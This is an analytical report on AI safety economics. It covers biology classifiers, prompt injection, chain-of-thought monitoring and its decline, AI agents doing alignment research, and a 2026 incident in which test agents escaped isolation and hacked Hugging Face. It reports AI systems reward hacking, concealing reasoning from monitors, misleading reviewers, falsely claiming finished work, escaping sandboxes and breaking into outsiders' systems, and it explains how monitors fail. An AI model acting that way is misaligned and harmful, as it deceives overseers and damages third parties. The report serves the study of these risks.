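In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained it, which reduced blocked biology questions by about 85%. People could again ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's next model came in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, while only vetted customers get direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

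OpenAI also screens for biology in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and one that uses more compute examines it further if needed. Anthropic's first stage is instead designed to detect attempts to evade the safeguards, whatever the apparent subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that not every company has such classifiers.

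### Why companies pay to protect strangers

Company policy is the best-documented reason. Sharma and colleagues say they did their work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Staff conviction is a closely related reason. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards, the model could help people create biological weapons. Amodei writes that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models and cut into profits, but that using them is "the right thing to do".

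Law has played a smaller part so far. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their safeguards. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that nothing required companies to keep their classifiers. He worried that competitors could save money by dropping them, and argued that targeted legislation on biological risks might soon be justified.

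Liability and reputation are closer to market motives. A developer could face lawsuits after an attack, but a pandemic would cost far more than any company could pay. Reputation may matter more. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had blocked, including a request for help writing a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The company said it had a responsibility to disclose such cases. It was also preparing to go public, as Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes, and investors may prefer a company that looks careful.

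Work done because of policy, conviction or law counts as direct effort, not as a market spillover, because it depends on people trying to make AI safer. People worried about catastrophic risk wrote Anthropic's policy, which led to its classifiers. It would be a mistake to credit the market with those classifiers and conclude that safety campaigners are less needed, because the classifiers are a result of the campaigners' success.

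The usual tallies of safety work also miss much of this direct effort. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing doesn't include the cost of running classifiers for customers. If classifiers cost 5% as much as running the model itself, that would be about $50 million for every $1 billion spent on running the model.

DNA synthesis, an older industry, gives some idea of how much protection the market provides without a legal requirement. US federal law does not require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Some of those providers may have had screening that failed, but the market had still not produced reliable protection.

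Commercial pressure improves safeguards once a company has decided to have them. Anthropic had business reasons to make its classifiers cheaper to run and to stop them from blocking questions about symptoms. These improvements are a safety spillover because a competitor gains less by dropping a safeguard that adds 1% to running costs than one that adds 24%. However, customer complaints only push companies to reduce wrongful refusals, since customers don't complain when a classifier lets a dangerous question through.

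### What one defence does for the other

The general techniques transfer well between the two kinds of defence. Sharma and colleagues published their classifiers seven months before Anthropic announced its browser extension, whose defences also rely on classifiers and on people paid to find weaknesses. The similarity doesn't prove that one system grew out of the other. But if the extension's defences did draw directly on the earlier work, then work begun for safety reasons helped a commercial product, which is the opposite of the hidden-budget claim.

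Some of the strongest defences against prompt injection have little use against biological misuse. An agent's owner, who wants a prompt injection to fail, can restrict the agent's permissions or ask to approve its actions. When the user is the attacker, as in biological misuse, asking for the user's approval achieves nothing. The answer itself may also be the harm, with no later action for a separate program to block.

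A model can also become more resistant to prompt injection without becoming better at refusing malicious requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reported. But when it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It did improve in long conversations about biological weapons, a danger the company's policy specifically covers. This is only one model from one company, but it fits the pattern we would expect if customers pay for protection against injection and other safeguards depend on company policy.

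The two defences can work against each other. Researchers at the security company Tracebit hid short texts in decoy passwords to trigger the safety refusals of any AI agent that broke in. Help Net Security reports that in 152 simulated runs with five models, the share of agents that achieved at least one of their goals fell from 91% to 15%. The trick works only because the attacking agents have misuse safeguards and are still vulnerable to prompt injection, so better injection defences could make it less effective.

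The most valuable spillover from this commercial work may be controls outside the model. A program that blocks every action the company hasn't allowed will restrain an agent whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has developed harmful goals of its own. Businesses have reason to buy such controls for the agents they use, but the controls protect only the systems on which they are installed.

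## Written reasoning as an unplanned safety benefit

A program that blocks forbidden actions reveals little about why an agent attempted them. Since 2024, overseers have often been able to find out by reading the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many leading models write out before they answer. Developers adopted CoT because it improved performance, and the safety benefit was unplanned.

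### How models came to reason in writing

In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when a prompt told them to write out their reasoning. For example, a model asked for the price of 17 tickets at £23 each might give a wrong number if it answers immediately. It is more likely to be right if it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51.

This works because of how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from earlier ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it back. A model with L layers can do about L steps in sequence before it writes anything, and about n × L steps if it writes n words first. For a model with 100 layers (an illustrative number), writing 500 words first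 raises the limit from about 100 steps to about 50,000.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI began selling in 2024, get extra training in writing out their reasoning. Developers mostly reward a correct final answer rather than grading the reasoning itself.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Its roughly forty authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The paper pointed out that training pushes a model's answers to look helpful and harmless but does not directly push its reasoning to do the same. The reasoning may therefore reveal an intention to misbehave that doesn't show in the answer. Models often wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag such cases for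 review.

The paper gives two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its chain of thought. On hard tasks, the model needs to write because it can't do enough steps without writing them down. On easier ones, it may merely tend to write out its reasoning, and further training could change that tendency. Monitoring is therefore most dependable for harms that require long planning, such as sabotage that has to escape notice. Korbak and colleagues thought many of the most severe risks required such planning, but warned that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI with high-stakes work.

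Customers didn't ask for written reasoning, and most never saw it in full. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, ChatGPT showed users a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Why developers shouldn't punish bad thoughts

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker language model to read a stronger one's reasoning. The weaker model could catch misbehaviour that was harder to spot from actions alone. But penalising suspicious reasoning during training can teach a model to keep cheating while hiding its plans to do so.

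Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly, passing the test earns 1 point, and training deducts p points for suspicious reasoning. An honest failure earns 0, an open cheat earns 1 − p, and a cheat with innocent-looking reasoning earns 1. Raising p discourages open cheating, but concealed cheating still earns the most. The model therefore learns to keep cheating in a way the developer can't detect by reading its reasoning, which is why OpenAI's researchers advised against this kind of training.

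Korbak and colleagues cite that work to warn that even developers who use a monitor only to find and repair faulty training tasks may, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less. They don't want an absolute ban on training the written reasoning itself, however, because shaping how a model reasons might make it safer.

Companies have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its automated graders could see models' reasoning during training, including in 1.5% of recorded attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that its mistake did little damage. OpenAI had found no easily measurable effect on the grades, and its monitorability scores had stayed fairly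 constant.

The reviewer said this removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry was that training could suppress rare statements without changing the average score. For example, if a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall. The reviewer put the chance that some suppression like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

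OpenAI built a system to detect such mistakes. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, it also said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

### Commercial reasons to write less

Each word of written reasoning uses computing power and delays the answer. Inc. Russia reports an OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its greater use of computing power gives a company handling millions of requests a strong reason to choose the other. Developers can also penalise length during training, which may lead the model to skip important steps in its written reasoning.

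Even ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Developers judge a model's initial training partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, and much of capabilities spending goes towards lowering it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning.

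New designs could have a larger effect. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes. With four passes, the model in the earlier example could take up to 400 reasoning steps without writing anything, instead of 100. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Other experimental designs reason in long lists of numbers that are never turned into words, so a monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

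Companies may also be tempted to train models to produce cleaner reasoning if customers can see all of it, since an offensive or alarming passage could cause legal trouble or bad publicity. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users. Customer demand usually supports the hidden-budget claim, but here it could make the safety benefit disappear sooner.

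### Whether the text reflects the computation

A chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model. To test how faithful it is, researchers can add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. They then check whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell if the hint changed the answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that adding a patient's opinion to one set of health questions changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A monitor had trouble detecting the opinion's influence even when the reasoning was long.

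OpenAI scores these tests with a measure that combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, while one that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. Scores generally rise when the model writes more.

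*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easier-to-run checks of two qualities, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). These can differ, because a clear text may still omit an important step.

Monitoring can work even when a model's written reasoning is incomplete. If a model writes down a plan to sabotage its task, its overseers have good reason to investigate. But a chain of thought that shows no sign of harmful intent is weak evidence that the model is safe, particularly on a task it could do without writing, because the model may do harmful reasoning silently.

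### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Evidence from March 2026 looked encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a test of whether models can follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can't follow such instructions will probably struggle to disguise its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they managed 38% to 69% when the instruction applied to their final answer. Reinforcement learning had reduced this control more than tenfold.

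Six months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions about that reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the figure for GPT-5.5 Thinking was only 1.7%. Unlike in the March results, the model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, but was fairly confident that graders had put no significant direct pressure on the text and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't explain the increase. If that is right, keeping graders away from the reasoning is not enough to preserve its value.

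Astra also needs less written reasoning. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. On OpenAI's monitorability tests, Astra scored below Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because its shorter reasoning left out evidence, and sometimes it wrote almost nothing. Astra's actions alone revealed more than Sol's, but a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions still generally did worse with Astra.

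When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors with access to its actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI released the model anyway because Astra respected security and safety limits more often than Sol in its alignment tests. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the company also uses the chain of thought to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. As the chain of thought becomes less informative, good test results become harder to interpret. OpenAI said it would not accept a decline beyond some limit, which it didn't define, without new ways to show that models stay aligned outside their training.

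In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing it out, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect signs of monitorability. Inc. Russia notes that in some trials the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

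### Counting a benefit that may not last

In 2025, written reasoning was probably one of the most valuable safety spillovers. It gave overseers some view of a model's intentions, which could help them catch the failures that customers are least likely to notice. Someone estimating the hidden safety budget that year could reasonably have credited capabilities spending with a large contribution, but the estimate would have been too high by the end of 2026. The spending that produced reasoning models also pays for lower perplexity and faster answers, so the relevance rate of commercial work can fall, or turn negative, even as that work grows.

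A count should therefore allow for how long a spillover will last. Suppose monitoring is worth 100 safety researchers, and each year there is a 30% chance that it stops working. Its expected value after three years is 100 × 0.7³, or about 34 researchers. Nobody knows the real probability, but treating it as zero is no longer reasonable.

Reading the text also takes direct effort. OpenAI runs monitors on all of Astra's work with tools, at "significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Without monitors and people to act on their warnings, the text would protect nobody. The text makes those people more effective, so it raises the value of an extra safety researcher, contrary to what the hidden-budget objection predicts.

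Direct effort may be able to preserve or replace the benefit. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to beat one. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, though this doesn't show that the method would work on a model like Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has added probes of a model's internal activity. These probes don't depend on what the model writes.

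A company could also keep selling models that need to reason at length, accepting higher costs and slower answers. Customers would see only a worse product, so the decision would have to come from people who cared about safety, or from a rule that also applied to competitors.

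## AI models that do safety research

AI models can do some of the safety work themselves, such as surveying papers, writing the code for an experiment and searching another model for faults. Newer models do this better than older ones, so supporters of the hidden-budget claim can argue that capabilities spending buys research tools for safety.

The argument depends on models being good at safety research in particular. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that already help build their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

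### Ten failures with a score

In a broader study from August 2026 (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public tests.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
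| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an advantage the task doesn't need |
| Deception | Making a statement under pressure that contradicts what the model knows |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Changing what it writes because of a person's demographic group |
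| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information in the wrong setting |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to find a training method that made a small open model behave better:

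1. Four other agents surveyed the published research.
2. Each researcher agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected any method that used the test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
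5. The agent posted the score and code for the others to use, then started again. This went on for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which rewards even improvement. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives a geometric mean of 43%, while closing 50% on all three gives 50%. If a method brought no improvement on one of the tests, it scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

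According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

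On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get that far. The difference was most striking for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six people's proposals averaged 20%. But the best of those proposals seems to have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap, since Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better.

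Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people, mainly because the human participants couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. A single trial run might have shown the participants what to fix. The participants may also not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading companies can have more time and resources.

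The team thinks the study supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. The price makes this attractive. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, excluding the cost of chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost more, at $1,200, based on the study's rate of $150 an hour.

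Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. Both groups read the same published literature, so this doesn't show that agents can do without human research. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. Safety researchers had written much of that literature and built many of the tests, so the agents were amplifying earlier direct work on safety.

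In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced both scores, while Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures, such as political bias.

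The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which is a fair description of the study's scope. Customers already want companies to fix several of the ten failures, such as hallucination and prompt injection. An agent of this kind needs a test to work against, and people tend to write tests for faults they have already seen.

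### Research without a score

Much research has no numerical score for agents to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. They then asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to safety research. The other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data.

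These agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't explain why they did so much worse than the agents in Anthropic's study. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. They did all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to faulty computing set-ups and hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

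The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers objected to the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

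The study is limited because it covers only two papers. Its reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same question themselves, using their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar faults, so the problem wasn't specific to one set-up. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

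The two studies suggest that in 2026 AI models were already good at improving a score but much worse at deciding what a score meant or which question to ask next, and safety research needs both kinds of work.

### Models that audit other models

Auditing is one of the more promising uses of AI labour, because a model can hold thousands of test conversations in the time a person takes to hold a few. Petri, the open-source tool used for the audits in Anthropic's study, simulates multi-turn conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic has also published a method for finding categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character, so that developers can identify them before release.

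*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that audits a model for safety failures and reduces them with little human help. The agent lowered failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, and it did better than methods that don't adapt to what they find.

Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor complaints. The AI reviewers never decisively recommended the agents' final drafts. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

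### What happens when everyone gets the tools

Suppose AI tools multiply the output of safety researchers by ten. Capabilities researchers will have the same tools. The table starts from a ratio of 100 units of capabilities work to 1 unit of safety work. One step is the progress that comes from 100 units of capabilities work. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Before the tools | After the tools |
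|---|---|---|
| Safety work per year | 1 | 10 |
| Capabilities work per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ratio of capabilities to safety | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Steps of capability progress per year | 1 | 10 |
| Safety work per step | 1 | 1 |
| Time per step | 12 months | About 5 weeks |

Absolute safety effort rises tenfold, but each new generation of models arrives with no more safety work behind it than before. If s and k are the amounts by which tools multiply safety and capabilities work, D and K are the original amounts, and C is the capabilities work needed for one step, then

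safety work per step = C × (s × D) ÷ (k × K)

When s and k are equal, they cancel, so the tenfold increase helps only if safety doesn't have to keep pace with capabilities. Work that people do at human speed, such as passing a law or reviewing the evidence as experts, has a tenth of the time per step.

Safety work per step could still rise if later steps are harder. If each step came to need 300 units of capabilities work, there would be three units of safety work per step. But that would also happen without the tools. Shortages of computing power might slow capabilities research more than safety research, making k smaller than s, or they might do the reverse.

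The tools still matter in this example. If only capabilities researchers used them, safety work per step would fall to 0.1, so safety teams have to adopt them just to prevent that drop. Someone also has to build the tests, monitors and research software that turn a commercial model into a useful safety researcher. Anthropic's study was direct effort of this kind.

### How much AI labour goes to safety

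A company could improve on the 100 to 1 ratio by giving safety a larger share of its AI labour than of its human labour. AI labour is easier to reassign than people, because the same model can work on capabilities or study deception, while a capabilities engineer may not want to switch. But a company in a race may not choose to give safety that larger share.

Very little information is public, and the best figure is still that safety took 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that Anthropic classed work as capabilities if it served capabilities and safety equally, so the true share may be higher. It also reports that safety's share was 12% for research done by AI. If so, the ratio of other research to safety research was about 7 to 1 for AI labour and 16 to 1 for research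 computing overall, which would be good evidence that AI labour can favour safety.

However, EconoTimes describes the 12% as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work. If that is right, the figure does not measure how the AI labour was divided.

How companies divide AI agents between safety and capabilities will matter more as agents do more of the research. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent may accomplish less in a day than a person, but a company that staffs its safety teams well and assigns nearly all of its agents to capabilities would look safer by headcount than it is.

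### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, partly by building an automated alignment researcher. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got far less through the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, the company disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

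The wording would have made the pledge hard to enforce anyway. A source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

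The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic gave its agents the same problem in April 2026, so even an underfunded safety team produced a question that AI could work on.

Companies have since put more resources into safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The match with the figure in the old pledge is a coincidence, and the added computing is for monitoring agents rather than for research. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 additional Anthropic employees, including some senior technical leaders, are moving to safety projects. Neither company has committed a fixed share of its total computing power to these changes.

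A new pledge would need a clear definition and a way to check it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do and publish the totals. In its illustration of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. Dean and Larsen think that with strong auditing, the error could be as low as about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests tying the pledge to a capability index, so that it takes effect when models reach a certain level.

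Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking extra computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers increases safety work without changing when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research also delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but postpones the benefits to customers. In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Those starting risks are assumptions, so the results are better for comparing policies than for prediction.

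### Why safety research may gain less from the tools

The worked example assumed that tools help both kinds of research equally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance. They can't safely test this directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

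People are often bad at such judgements, so training an agent on human approval can teach it to make the mistakes that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute therefore worry that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong assurance that a model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose AI tools do checkable work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. If 95% of a 100-day capabilities project is checkable, the project now takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days. If 80% of a 100-day safety project is checkable, it takes 8 + 20 = 28 days. Capabilities work becomes 6.9 times as fast and safety work 3.6 times as fast, so the amount of safety work done per step of capabilities progress falls by almost half. These percentages are made up, but OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

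Agents built on the same model can produce many safety studies very quickly, but they are likely to share flaws, so their studies may provide less evidence together than the same number of independent studies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ten studies test it, and each would always give a reassuring result for a safe model and would do so half the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that makes them reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten results then lower the chance of scheming only to about 9%.

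Human researchers make these mistakes too, and AI labour could help catch them. One approach is to break a hard judgement into smaller questions whose answers people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this might help, but point out that some of those questions will still be matters of judgement, and that existing methods for combining the answers don't handle shared errors well.

Chen and colleagues have a related concern that some of the harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour, but finding these failures could take many long runs. The researchers expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

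### When the researcher is part of the problem

The newest model is usually the most useful research assistant, but it is also the one people know least about. In the Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, a model that had learned to cheat deliberately wrote a weak tool when asked to help with safety research. A misaligned assistant might also do poor work without planning sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

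Chen and colleagues checked their own agents for cheating. A monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases it wrote training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from a cheating attempt. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its reasoning. It is risky to depend on this in later models, given the decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals.

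Some of the best support for the hidden-budget claim comes from AI models that do safety research. The forum post *PSA* notes that many researchers hope to make current models trustworthy enough to help align the next ones. If that plan works, production alignment matters well beyond the products on sale, because it determines whether the models doing safety research can be trusted. One commenter thought that aligning the earliest superhuman systems might be enough, provided those systems had time to work out how to align their successors.

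The pace of AI development determines how much time there is for safety research. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the worked example, which has ten steps a year, that would be more than a third of the time between steps. The wait would help safety research more if safety researchers could use the new model during it.

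Oversight also gets harder when agents work in groups, as they did in the August study. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time that month. Automated checks screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Across more than a billion decisions, that is over 21,000 blocked actions in a month. The number of harmful actions that got through is unknown.

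## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the companies' response

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Companies usually have less commercial reason to prevent harm to third parties, but these developers stopped training runs, delayed a model and moved staff to security work. If the harm itself caused that response, the market may protect third parties better than critics expect, at least after some have been harmed.

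### What happened and who was harmed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models, without the safeguards it uses in its products, through a very difficult hacking test. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to contact one another and get online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

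The agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

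The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. The agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

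Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and publicly admitted its involvement two days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

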